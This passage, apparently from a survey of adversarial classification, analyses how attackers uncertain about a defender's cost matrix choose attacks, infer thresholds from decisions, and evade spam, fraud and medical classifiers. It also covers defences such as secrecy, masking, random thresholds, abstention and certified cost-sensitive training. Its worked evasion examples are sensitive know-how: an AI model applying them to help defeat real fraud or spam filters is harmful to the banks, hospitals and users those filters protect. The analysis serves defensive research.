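The value to an attacker of learning the true cost matrix can't be negative, because the attacker could ignore the information. It is zero if a single attack is best against every candidate matrix.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies people who choose in this way. A loan applicant, for example, doesn't know which classifier the lender uses but has a probability distribution over the possibilities. The applicant changes their details to maximise the probability of acceptance minus the manipulation cost. The spam example fits this model if the payoff for success is scaled to 1, so that each word costs 0.05.

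Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best change is intractable in general, although efficient methods exist for some cases, including linear classifiers with few features. The spam example is easy because the possible classifiers differ only in their thresholds. A message that passes the strictest one passes them all, so the spammer needs only one disguise per threshold. With three or more classes, different cost matrices can move the borders in different directions, so an input that gets past one classifier may fail against another. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the applicant gives the true classifier some positive probability, reasoning that its past decisions shaped the applicant's beliefs. That assumption may not hold for a spammer facing a new filter.

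### Cost-maximisers and the average matrix

A cost-maximising attacker has the same kind of choice, with the defender's loss as the payoff. In the earlier hospital example, the attacker could cause either four false alarms, at a cost of 3 each, or one missed case of class 3. This time, the attacker thinks a missed case costs either 5 or 20, with equal probability.

The false alarms cost the hospital 12 for certain, while the missed case costs either 5 or 20, with an average of 12.5. An attacker who maximises expected damage therefore chooses the missed case, and one who maximises the minimum damage chooses the false alarms. An attacker who knew the true cost would choose the false alarms when a missed case costs 5 and the missed case when it costs 20. The average damage would then be 16, which is 3.5 more than the attacker can expect without knowing the cost.

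In this example, only the average cost matters for the choice. If an attack makes the defender predict class A when the truth is class B, and C_M(A,B) is the cost under candidate matrix M, the expected damage is

Σ_M π(M) · C_M(A,B) = C̄(A,B)

where C̄ is the prior mean matrix, the average of all the candidates weighted by their probabilities. The attacker can use C̄ as if it were the true matrix under two conditions. The attacker must know the decision rule, so that the prediction following each attack is the same whichever candidate is true. The payoff must also be linear in the matrix, which it is when the attacker simply adds up the costs of the mistakes. Subtracting a manipulation cost changes nothing, since that cost doesn't depend on the matrix.

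The average matrix doesn't determine the value of information. If the attacker thought that a missed case cost either 12 or 13, the average would still be 12.5 and the best choice would still be the missed case. But learning the true cost would be worthless, because the missed case would do at least as much damage as the false alarms either way.

For an attacker who knows only the cost ratios, the unit used to average the costs can change which attack looks better. The example above fixes the cost of a false alarm at 3. If the attacker instead measures costs in missed cases, four false alarms cost either 12/5 = 2.4 or 12/20 = 0.6 missed cases. The average is 1.5, so the false alarms now look like the better choice. Both calculations use the same ratios and probabilities, but the first assumes a fixed monetary cost for a false alarm, while the second assumes one for a missed case. An attacker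 who wants to maximise the hospital's loss in money therefore needs to estimate the size of the costs as well as their ratios.

The average matrix can also mislead when the hospital uses its secret matrix to make predictions. For a scan of true class 3 to which the model gives zero probability of class 2, minimum-cost prediction misses the case when the probability of class 3 is below 3/(m + 3), where m is the cost of a missed case. This threshold is 0.375 for m = 5, 0.130 for m = 20, and 0.194 for the average matrix, with m = 12.5. An attacker who relies on the average and lowers the probability to 0.19 succeeds only if m is 5, for an expected damage of 2.5. Lowering it to 0.13 works in both cases and raises the expected damage to 12.5. A larger m increases the damage from a missed case but also lowers the threshold the attacker must reach, and the average matrix does not show this connection.

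The maxi-min attack of Hartnett and colleagues has the same difficulty, because it raises the lowest of several expected costs. For a scan with probabilities (0.8, 0, 0.2), the lowest expected cost is 1.0 if m is 5 and 2.4 if m is 20. The average of these is 1.7, but the average matrix gives 2.4. An attacker can avoid this error by calculating the lowest expected cost for each candidate matrix and averaging the results. This takes little extra computing time, because the network produces its probabilities only once per step.

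### Bayesian games

So far, the defender has not reacted to the attacker's uncertainty. A Bayesian game is a standard way to model both sides. Each player has a type, which determines that player's payoffs and is unknown to the opponent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review of Bayesian approaches to the field, describes the usual solution, from the economist John Harsanyi. Both players start from the same probability distribution over types, and each knows that the other does. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no type of either player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

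A game could represent the attacker's uncertainty about the cost matrix by treating the matrix as the defender's type. In the game in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, by Roussillon and Loiseau, the defender is the uncertain player and knows only the probability of each type of attacker. Both players know everything else, including the defender's cost for each false alarm. This game extends the one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, where both players know all the payoffs.

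Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can play optimally by choosing one number G for each type of attacker: the most that this type can gain on average. They illustrate this with 284,807 card payments made by European customers in 2013, and a single type of fraudster who gains the full amount A of an undetected payment and nothing from a detected one. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. In this case, their formula tells the bank to flag a payment with probability

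max(0, 1 − G/A)

The bank flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when ℓ was 0.006 and about 10% of the time when ℓ was 0.074. G was therefore about €70 in the first case and about €630 in the second.

By this formula, a payment of any amount A above G goes through with probability G/A, so the fraudster gains A × G/A = G on average. A fraudster who doesn't know ℓ and tries €700 averages about €70 against the first bank and €630 against the second. Even an informed fraudster could not average more, so knowing the bank's false-alarm cost would not increase this fraudster's average gain.

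This depends on the bank flagging payments at random with exactly these probabilities, and on attempts being free. If each attempt cost €100 and the bank kept the same strategy, an informed fraudster would not attack the first bank. If the two banks were equally likely, the information would then be worth €15 per attempt.

Roussillon and Loiseau also relax some of their assumptions, but only for the defender. The defender can learn a good strategy from labelled examples without knowing how common attacks are, what legitimate data look like in general, or how likely each type of attacker is. They have no similar result for an attacker who doesn't know the cost of a false alarm.

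A player may also be unsure of the probabilities themselves. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) treats uncertainty about the opponents' types separately from uncertainty about the distribution that the types come from. A spammer, for example, may not know the filter's threshold, and may also not know how common each threshold is. A spammer who cares only about expected payoff can average the possible distributions into one, but a risk-averse spammer may want to treat the two uncertainties differently.

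Work that gives the attacker this kind of uncertainty is less common. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review, reports that researchers have paid too little attention to the defender's uncertainty about who the adversaries are, what they can do and what they want. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) models a convoy choosing a route while an opponent tries to make it costlier. It gives the opponent perfect knowledge of the payoffs and costs, and leaves the case of an opponent without that knowledge to future work.

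*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) models an uninformed attacker, who has broken into a network without knowing how its defences are configured. The defender acts when its belief that an intruder is present passes a threshold. The attacker starts with a guess about the chance of setting off an alert, and revises their beliefs whenever the defender acts against a machine the attacker controls. According to the paper, the results depend heavily on good priors. However, the attacker's beliefs are about the defender's settings, not the costs that may have led to them.

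### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops the requirement that both players share a prior. The analysis is done for one player, usually the defender, who treats the opponent's decision as a random event and forecasts it by modelling the decision problem the opponent faces.

The spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues forecasts the spammer's choices in this way. In their model, the spammer doesn't know whether the filter will block a given message and has a probability distribution over the chance that it will. Let p̄ be the mean of that distribution for the message produced by attack a. The spammer's expected payoff is

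p̄ · (payoff if blocked) + (1 − p̄) · (payoff if delivered)

An evader who is uncertain about the cost matrix needs only the mean probability of detection, p̄, for each possible disguise. In the three-threshold example, all the spammer needs to know about the filter is that p̄ is 1 for no added words, 2/3 for 4 words, 1/3 for 9 and 0 for 13.

Naveiro and colleagues recognise that the spammer's beliefs about being blocked should depend on what the spammer believes about the defender's payoffs. But those beliefs depend on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. The researchers suggest stopping when the defender has no more information to go on. In practice, they simplify by assuming that p̄, the spammer's expected chance of being caught, is close to the filter's own probability that the altered message is spam. That probability doesn't depend on the filter's costs,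 so raising the penalty for blocking legitimate email would make the filter block fewer messages without changing the modelled spammer's p̄.

The test used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and a simulated spammer who could add one word to each message. Under attack, an ordinary filter with equal error costs was 76.1% accurate and missed half the spam. The filter that modelled the spammer was 91.9% accurate and missed 17.7%. The simulated spammer knew the true chance of being blocked, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter works against an attacker who has to guess the costs.

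Another experiment by Naveiro and colleagues comes closer. They gave the spammer inaccurate beliefs about the chance of being blocked, and compared their filter with one designed as if the spammer's beliefs were known exactly. When the beliefs were nearly accurate, the two filters performed about equally well, as long as theirs did not allow for too much uncertainty. When the beliefs were far off, theirs did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% in every version of the test. They did not report how much profit the spammer lost through bad beliefs.

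The review *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a more general model that fits an unknown cost matrix well. The defender has private information v and makes a decision d, such as choosing a classifier. The attacker sees d but not v. The attacker starts with a prior over v, updates it after seeing d, and chooses the attack with the highest expected payoff. If v is the cost matrix, this is the expected-payoff rule from the spam example, with the attacker's beliefs about the matrix updated after seeing the classifier. Like the work of Naveiro and colleagues, the review is meant to help the defender forecast attacks, so it also describes the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs and beliefs.

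### Guessing the wrong manipulation costs

Most of this work concerns a defender who doesn't know the attacker, but some of its results also apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defender. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study how much harm a wrong guess about costs can do when an organisation must commit to one classifier without knowing how hard it is for people to change their data. They use the term "cost matrix" for a table of these manipulation costs, not for the defender's losses from mistakes.

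They prove that even a small error in the assumed manipulation costs can ruin the classifier. For any two different sets of costs, there is a population on which a classifier can be perfect under either set, but every classifier that is perfect under one set is wrong half the time under the other. This is a worst case, so they also study an ordinary one, in which two equally common classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. Suppose the average member of each class is two standard deviations from the boundary. With the right manipulation costs, the classifier is wrong about 2.3% of the time. Their formula gives these error rates when the organisation misjudges how far people will move:

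| Misjudged distance, in standard deviations | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 48.9% |

Underestimating the difficulty of manipulation does as much harm as overestimating it. Some qualified people have to change their data to be accepted, and a classifier designed to counter more manipulation than actually occurs turns them away.

A small error can be just as damaging to an attacker. Suppose the filter's true penalty for blocking legitimate email is 10, but the spammer guesses 14. The spammer then calculates a log threshold of about 2.01, when the true one is 1.70, and adds 12 words when 13 are needed. The filter blocks the message, and the spammer loses 12 instead of gaining 7.

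However, an evader facing two classes can safely overestimate the filter's strictness. This only wastes words, because a message that passes a strict threshold also passes a lenient one. Neither overestimating nor underestimating is as safe for a cost-maximiser. In the hospital example, overestimating the cost of a missed case can lead the attacker to cause one when four false alarms would do more damage, and underestimating it can lead to the opposite mistake.

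Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the classifier that performs best in the worst case over a set of plausible manipulation costs. They advise making the set large enough to contain the true costs but no larger than necessary. The spammer who added a far-fetched penalty of 2 made the set too large. Their method is for an organisation that gets only one attempt. An attacker is in that position only when test queries are impossible or too risky.

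### Inferring beliefs from attacks

A defender may also try to infer an attacker's beliefs from its attacks. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by its knowledge (what it thinks the defender's model is), capability (which changes it can make) and objective (which outcomes it wants). Their method searches for a combination of the three that would produce the observed attacks. It assumes that the defender has both the original and the altered inputs and knows the general mathematical form of the attacker's problem.

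For linear models, an attack provably can't reveal the combination that produced it. Even if the defender knows two of the combination's three parts, some value of the third will explain any attack. In tests on linear models, the method often reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, while its estimates of the attacker were further from the truth than its starting guesses.

More complex models revealed more about the attacker, because the best attack then varied with the input. On synthetic data with a quadratic model, the method recovered the attacker's objective almost exactly but the attacker's knowledge poorly. On a scale where 0 means no better than the starting guess and 1 means exact recovery, knowledge scored 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and only 0.49 to 0.50 after 5,000.

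Poor estimates did little harm to the defences built on them. When the method estimated the attacker's knowledge, the defences achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement possible with perfect information. On one set of handwritten digits, the score for recovering that knowledge was around 0.1, yet the defence achieved 95% to 97% of the possible improvement. Even perfect information often brought only a small improvement. For the same digits, it raised the average probability the model gave the correct class by only 0.065.

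An attacker's beliefs about the cost matrix would be hard to infer from their attacks. Choi and colleagues define knowledge as a belief about the defender's model, so a cost-maximiser's beliefs about the matrix would count as part of the objective. An attacker who causes missed cases instead of false alarms at a hospital may believe that missed cases cost the hospital more, or may want missed cases for other reasons, and the attacks would look the same either way.

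A cost matrix that an attacker infers from a defender's decisions can be wrong and still reproduce those decisions. Such a matrix is good enough for evasion, just as a wrong estimate of the attacker was good enough for the defences of Choi and colleagues, but an attacker trying to maximise cost can't rely on it.

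## Keeping the matrix secret as a defence

If knowing the cost matrix helps an attacker, the obvious precaution is to keep it secret. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of precaution. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. A defender could argue that the cost matrix is the classifier's key, so keeping it secret is consistent with the principle.

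### How a cost matrix differs from a key

A cost matrix is much easier to guess than a cryptographic key. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values. Hartnett and colleagues asked whether missing a tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, which gives an attacker only three likely values to try. Even an attacker with no idea of the ratio has only about 100 values to choose between when estimating the cost threshold c to the nearest 0.01.

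A classifier that uses minimum-cost prediction reveals a little about its costs with every decision near the threshold, whereas a modern cipher reveals practically nothing about its key, however many messages an eavesdropper collects. An attacker with a copy of the model needs only about seven chosen queries to find c to within 0.01.

The biggest difference between a cost matrix and a cryptographic key is that a company can replace a stolen key within minutes with one that works just as well. A hospital can't replace its cost matrix this way, because the matrix reflects real harms, such as the harm of a missed tumour. The cost ratio changes only when treatments, prices or priorities change, so an attacker who learns it once can use it for a long time. If the hospital put different numbers into its software, its decisions would no longer minimise its real costs, and a cost-maximising attacker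 would still know those costs.

A defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would assume that attackers know the matrix, and would look for protection that doesn't depend on keeping it secret, such as certified defences.

### What secrecy is still worth

A defender can follow Kerckhoffs's warning against depending on secrecy and still keep the cost matrix private. Doing so usually costs the defender nothing, and it makes attacks harder because the attacker has to pay for test queries, risk having accounts blocked, or change each input more than necessary as a safety margin. This can deter an attacker with little to gain, like the spammer in the earlier example, who did best not to attack when a delivered message was worth only 10.

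However, the benefit may not last. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, includes an experiment on a different kind of secret. A network administrator looks for attackers by counting how often each user accesses a valuable server. The administrator then adds a second measure, how often a user's connections to other machines fail, because scanning a network for weaknesses tends to produce many failed connections. The administrator did best while the attacker was unaware of the second measure. Once the attacker found out, the administrator lost most of the benefit but still did better than with one measure. A secret cost matrix could lose its value in the same way, possibly without the defender noticing.

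### Masking the costs

Since decisions leak information about costs, a defender might deliberately make slightly worse decisions to mislead anyone watching. Researchers call this masking and have developed it mainly for radar.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a radar that adapts its signals to the target it is tracking. Within its resource limits, the radar chooses the response with the highest utility, a score for how well the response serves its purpose. An opponent who works out the utility function can predict what the radar will do and jam it. To find the function, the opponent uses a test from economics that checks whether a shopper's purchases at different prices are consistent with getting the most satisfaction for their money. Any utility function that satisfies the test's inequalities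 is a possible explanation of the behaviour.

The true utility function always passes this test. Its margin is the distance by which it passes, and a function with a large margin stands out as a good explanation. The radar therefore changes its responses to make the margin smaller:

new margin ≤ (1 − η) × original margin

The radar's operator chooses the masking coefficient η, a number between 0 and 1. At η = 0 the radar behaves as usual, and at η = 1 the true utility function only just passes the test. The radar searches for the responses that meet this condition while sacrificing the least total utility, but the calculation is hard enough that it may find only a locally best solution. Krishnamurthy points to earlier numerical examples in which small sacrifices hid the utility function well.

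*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers the reverse problem, in which the opponent knows what the radar is trying to maximise and wants to find out the limits on its resources. The radar hides these limits by deliberately breaking them, using a formula to find the smallest violations that reduce the margin by the chosen amount. In a simulation with 100 rounds, a higher η required larger violations.

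The opponent in this simulation doesn't know that the radar is masking anything, and Pattanayak and colleagues leave opponents who know about the masking to future work. That case would be important for classifiers, because an attacker who knows that a bank always doubles its threshold can halve the threshold they observe to recover the real one. To mislead such an attacker, the bank has to make the size or direction of the change unpredictable.

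Masking can also become less effective over time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, studied software that hides its goal, like a driver who takes a route that could lead to any of three destinations. A computer program and 69 people tried to guess the destination. They found this harder than when the software didn't hide its goal, but the answer became clearer as they saw more of the route. Of the two methods of deception compared, the one that hid the goal better also earned less of the reward for reaching the real goal. A classifier can use a false threshold indefinitely because, unlike the driver, it has no destination to reach, but its misclassification costs stay higher for as long as it does so.

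### The price of masking with two classes

Suppose the true cost threshold is c = 0.1 and the defender hides it by using a different threshold t. Let a false positive cost 0.1 and a false negative 0.9, as in Laidlaw and Russell's simplified matrix. Suppose also that the model's probabilities are correct and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A share t of all inputs falls below the threshold and gets the negative label. Their average probability of being positive is t/2, so the false negatives add 0.9 × t × t/2 to the average cost. The other inputs, a share of 1 − t, get the positive label. Their average probability of being negative is (1 − t)/2, so the false positives add 0.1 × (1 − t) × (1 − t)/2. The total is

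average cost = 0.45·t² + 0.05·(1 − t)²

At the true threshold of 0.1, this is 0.045. At a threshold of 0.2, it is 0.050, so masking adds 0.005, or about 11%.

The change affects only inputs with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2, which make up 10% of the total. Labelling such an input negative instead of positive raises its expected cost by 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1. This is zero at the true threshold and 0.1 at the new one, with an average of 0.05, and 10% of 0.05 is 0.005. A larger shift affects more inputs and also costs more for each of them, so the price grows with the square of the shift:

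added cost = (t − c)² / 2

| Threshold in use | Cost ratio that an observer infers | Average cost | Added by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.04905 | 0.00405 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.04625 | 0.00125 |
| 0.10 (true) | 9 | 0.04500 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.05000 | 0.00500 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.06500 | 0.02000 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.12500 | 0.08000 |

In this example, the defender loses less by exaggerating the cost ratio than by understating it. The true ratio is 9, yet the defender loses less by making a missed positive look 99 times as bad as a false alarm than by making it look 4 times as bad. This is because a small change in the threshold changes the ratio a lot when the threshold is close to zero.

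The last row is maximum-probability prediction, which hides the costs completely because it doesn't use them. But it makes the average cost 2.8 times as high. Hartnett and colleagues found a similar difference on ImageNet without an attack.

The increase in expected cost also depends on how many inputs lie near the threshold. If 1% of inputs, instead of 10%, had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2, spread evenly over that range, moving the threshold to 0.2 would add only 0.0005.

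### Which attackers masking misleads

Masking can mislead a cost-maximising attacker. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank 9 times as much as a false alarm, but the bank uses a threshold of 0.2, from which an attacker infers a ratio of 4. With the same effort, the attacker can cause either one missed fraud or six false alarms, and chooses the false alarms, expecting them to do more damage. If a false alarm costs the bank 1, the attack costs it 6 instead of 9.

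Masking saves the bank 3 on this attack but costs it 0.05, in the same units, for every ordinary payment. It is therefore worthwhile only if the bank faces more than one such attack for every 60 ordinary payments. If the attacker had to choose between one missed fraud and three false alarms, masking would save nothing, because the missed fraud looks worse at either ratio. Masking would also fail against an attacker who estimates the bank's losses from general knowledge of fraud instead of from the bank's decisions.

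Masking does not mislead a fraudster who only wants to get a payment approved, because the bank's answers to test payments reveal the threshold it actually uses, 0.2. Masking makes evasion easier here, since the fraudster has to bring the fraud probability down to just below 0.2 instead of just below 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make evasion harder but block more legitimate payments.

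### Random thresholds

The defender can choose the threshold at random, so that the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. The main game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* shows how this can work even if the attacker knows all the costs and how likely the defender is to choose each threshold.

In this game, the attacker chooses how large an attack to make. A larger attack brings a larger reward, which the attacker keeps even if caught, but getting caught carries a fixed penalty. This fits malicious apps, which can earn money before an app store removes them, but not spam, which a filter can block before anyone reads it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms. The defender's thresholds apply to the size of the reward. With a threshold of 50, for example, the defender flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker 50 or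 more. These thresholds are different from the cost threshold c, which applies to the probability of an attack.

If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker could stay just below it. The best strategy is therefore to draw the threshold at random from a range. For possible rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in increasing order, each threshold inside this range has the probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / penalty for getting caught

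These probabilities make larger attacks no more profitable than smaller ones within the range. In the main numerical example, an attacker can access a server up to 100 times and gains 1 each time, and the penalty for getting caught is 120. Each threshold in the range therefore has a probability of 1/120. An attacker who goes from 80 accesses to 90 gains 10 more, but the chance of getting caught rises by 10/120, so the expected penalty also rises by 10.

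In this example, one user in five is an attacker, ordinary users access the server 20 times on average, and a false alarm costs 140. The defender's solution is to flag nobody about 36% of the time and otherwise draw a threshold from 24 to 100. An attacker who accesses the server 23 or more times earns 23 on average, regardless of the exact number.

The cost of a false alarm affects only where the range begins. If the other figures stay the same, the range begins at 24 for any false-alarm cost between about 115 and 158. If a false alarm costs 1,000, the range begins at 29, and the attacker's average payoff rises only from 23 to 28. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only a rough estimate of this cost. An attacker who makes 60 accesses without knowing the cost would still earn the maximum in both cases, as long as the defender keeps to these probabilities. But if the attacker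 always made 60 accesses, the defender could switch to a fixed threshold of 60 and catch every attack with almost no false alarms. To avoid this, the attacker has to vary the size of the attacks, and does best by imitating how often ordinary users make each of the larger numbers of accesses.

The random draw is much more like a cryptographic key than the cost matrix is. The attacker can't work it out from general knowledge, and the defender can replace it at any time without loss, because all the thresholds in the range are equally good against the attacker's best strategy. Drawing at random also guarantees that the defender's average result will be no worse than in the solution of the game, whatever the attacker does. But the defender has to keep drawing new thresholds, because an attacker can send test inputs to find one that stays fixed. Where the attacker gains only from undetected attacks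 and can retry without penalty, even frequent draws give limited protection, because at least one attempt is likely to meet a lenient threshold.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Some classifiers can also abstain, for example by marking a payment "review needed" instead of accepting or rejecting it. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, studies which inputs a classifier should abstain on when it can abstain on only a limited share. The paper deals with the decision boundary rather than the cost matrix, but the boundary matters both to evaders and to attackers who infer costs from decisions.

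Gaikwad's main example is a fraud filter that gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1, accepts payments that score below a boundary b, and can abstain on 30% of payments. It can choose these payments at random, or it can choose the 30% with scores closest to b. If scores are spread evenly and b is 0.6, the second method abstains on scores between 0.45 and 0.75.

Suppose a fraudster knows b and wants the filter to accept a payment that scores 0.59. With random abstention, each attempt has a 70% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 97.3%. With abstention near the boundary, the filter never accepts this payment, so the fraudster has to lower the score to 0.45. Gaikwad simulated attackers of this kind on two datasets, with up to 50 attempts each. They always succeeded against random abstention and never against abstention near the boundary.

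The second method has a drawback if the attacker is still trying to find b. When the filter abstains on a payment with a score of 0.5, the attacker learns that b is between 0.35 and 0.65, whereas a random abstention reveals nothing about b. Gaikwad points out that this makes little difference with a single score, because the attacker can find b quickly from the filter's ordinary answers, halving the range each time. With more complicated boundaries, the ordinary answers can be much less informative.

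To compare the two methods in general, let ε be the share of inputs on which the attacker's copy of the classifier is allowed to be wrong. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the possible boundaries are. It is the largest number of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of queries the attacker needs grows in proportion to

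- d/ε with random abstention, in the worst case
- d · log(1/ε) with abstention near the boundary

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, these expressions are 1,000 and about 66 (using logarithms to base 2).

The large difference depends on several conditions. The figure for random abstention applies only when the distribution of inputs makes the boundary especially hard to find from ordinary answers. For straight boundaries and normally distributed inputs, the two methods need about the same number of queries. The figure for abstention near the boundary applies only to fairly regular classifiers, such as linear classifiers or decision trees of limited depth, where the attacker can search along straight lines.

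The zone in which the classifier abstains must also be about as narrow as the precision the attacker wants. In the fraud example, it extends 0.15 on either side of b, so knowing that a payment is inside the zone locates b only to within 0.15. An attacker who knew this width could find the exact edge of the zone at 0.45 and add 0.15 to get b. Gaikwad doesn't rely on this method because it fails if the edge is blurred or the attacker doesn't know the exact width. A defender with a wide zone may therefore reveal less than the formula suggests.

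Abstaining on inputs near the boundary can be the best defence against an attacker who knows where the boundary is, because that attacker needs the filter to accept an input close to it. The same method can be the worst defence against an attacker who is still looking for the boundary, because each abstention shows that the input is close.

The filter could use a mixture, choosing between the two methods at random for each query. Gaikwad shows that no mixture beats another against both attackers. If the filter uses each method half the time and the abstention rate is 30%, an attacker who knows the boundary needs only 1/(0.5 × 0.7), or about 2.9, attempts on average. This mixture therefore gives up most of the protection against that attacker.

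In the experiments on learning the boundary, each query gave the attacker the label and a counterfactual, which is the closest input with the opposite label. Across seven tasks, attackers with counterfactuals needed between 5 and 200 times fewer queries to copy a simple classifier to within 2% error than attackers with labels alone. On a task that involved predicting people's incomes, the error after 200 queries was 1.8% with counterfactuals, 9.5% with labels for random inputs, and 5.3% with an established attack that uses only labels but chooses its queries carefully. An abstention would probably help attackers less than these figures suggest, because it shows only that the boundary is near, whereas a counterfactual shows almost exactly where it is. Gaikwad left for future work a direct test of abstention and the question of whether the results hold for more than two classes.

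Abstention can reveal more about the cost matrix if the defender uses costs to decide when to abstain. Suppose a false alarm costs a bank $10, a missed fraud $90 and a manual review $4.50. Approving a payment with fraud probability p has an expected cost of $90 × p, so a review is cheaper when p is above 0.05. Blocking the payment has an expected cost of $10 × (1 − p), so a review is cheaper when p is below 0.55. An attacker who finds these two limits and can estimate what a review costs can calculate both error costs, as $4.50/0.05 = $90 for a missed fraud and $4.50/(1 − 0.55) = $10 for a false alarm. If the bank only approved or blocked payments, its decisions would reveal no more than the 1-to-9 ratio of these costs. The filter in Gaikwad's example would not leak the costs this way, because it abstains on a fixed 30% of payments whatever a review costs.

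## Defences that hold whatever the attacker knows

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input will make the classifier predict a particular wrong label. It covers every permitted change, including the one an attacker with full copies of the model and the cost matrix would choose, so it holds whatever the attacker knows.

More inputs qualify for a cost-sensitive certificate than for an ordinary one, because a cost-sensitive certificate has to rule out only the wrong labels with a nonzero cost to the defender, rather than every wrong label.

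### Putting the matrix into certified training

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, trained neural networks so that more of their predictions could be certified in this way. Each network scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. For an image of true class B and a wrong label A, the certificate depends on the smallest lead B can have over A when no pixel changes by more than ε. Calculating this minimum exactly takes too long, so they used an existing method to calculate a lower limit on it, J_A. If J_A is above zero, no permitted change can make the network predict A. The certificate fails if J_A is below zero, but an attack may still be impossible because the true minimum may be above zero.

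Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the usual penalty for classification errors. The other, multiplied by a weight α, averages the following penalty over the images of each class:

log(1 + Σ_A C(A,B) · e^(−J_A))

(The paper writes the true class first.) A label with zero cost drops out of the sum, so this penalty does not train the network to resist it. Labels with higher costs need larger leads. A lead of about 4.3 over a label with cost 10 adds as little to the sum as a lead of 2 over a label with cost 1. Raising α gives more protection against costly mistakes but causes more ordinary errors.

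Zhang and Evans measure the result in two ways. For matrices that contain only zeros and ones, the cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images from sensitive classes for which the certificate fails on at least one costly label. For other matrices, the robust cost adds up the costs of every label the certificate can't rule out for an image, then averages these sums over the sensitive classes. This can overstate the damage, because the classifier gives each image only one label. If the certificate fails on labels that cost 10 and 3, the image's sum is 13, but the attacker can cause a loss of at most 10.

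They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.2 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. The cost-blind baseline was a network trained to resist all mistakes equally.

| Images | Costly mistakes | Measure | Cost-blind training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A 4 labelled as a 9 | Robust error | 10.08% | 1.02% |
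| Digits | Any mistake on an 8 | Robust error | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Digits | Any mistake on an odd digit | Robust error | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Digits | A digit labelled as a larger one, at the square of the difference | Robust cost | 2.245 | 0.947 |
| Photographs | A frog labelled as a bird | Robust error | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Photographs | Any mistake on a dog | Robust error | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Photographs | Any mistake on a vehicle, ten times as costly if labelled as an animal | Robust cost | 4.183 | 3.095 |

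The improvement was generally larger when the cost matrix penalised fewer types of mistake. The error rate on unaltered digits stayed close to the baseline's 3.39%. On the photographs it fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the matrix.

Another experiment compared four networks on the digits, using the squared-difference costs and a cost of 0.1 for labelling a digit as a smaller one.

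| Training | Errors without attack | Average cost without attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-sensitive only | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, cost-blind | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust and cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Ordinary cost-sensitive training cut the cost of natural mistakes by 70% but gave no certified protection. The figure of 85.197 means that the certificate failed on every costly label of every image. Even so, an attacker could cause an average loss of only about 29, because the classifier gives each image one label.

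### Certificates from random noise

J_A takes too long to calculate for large networks. In 2019, Hartnett and colleagues suggested combining cost-sensitivity with randomised smoothing, a newer kind of certificate. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* does this, and the details below come from its 2025 version.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The prediction is the most frequent label. A small change to the image can shift the shares of the labels by only a limited amount. Let p_B be the share of copies that get the true label B, p_A the share that get a wrong label A, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then A can't overtake B unless the size of the change is at least

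r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_B) − Φ⁻¹(p_A)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas the ε used above limits the change to each pixel.

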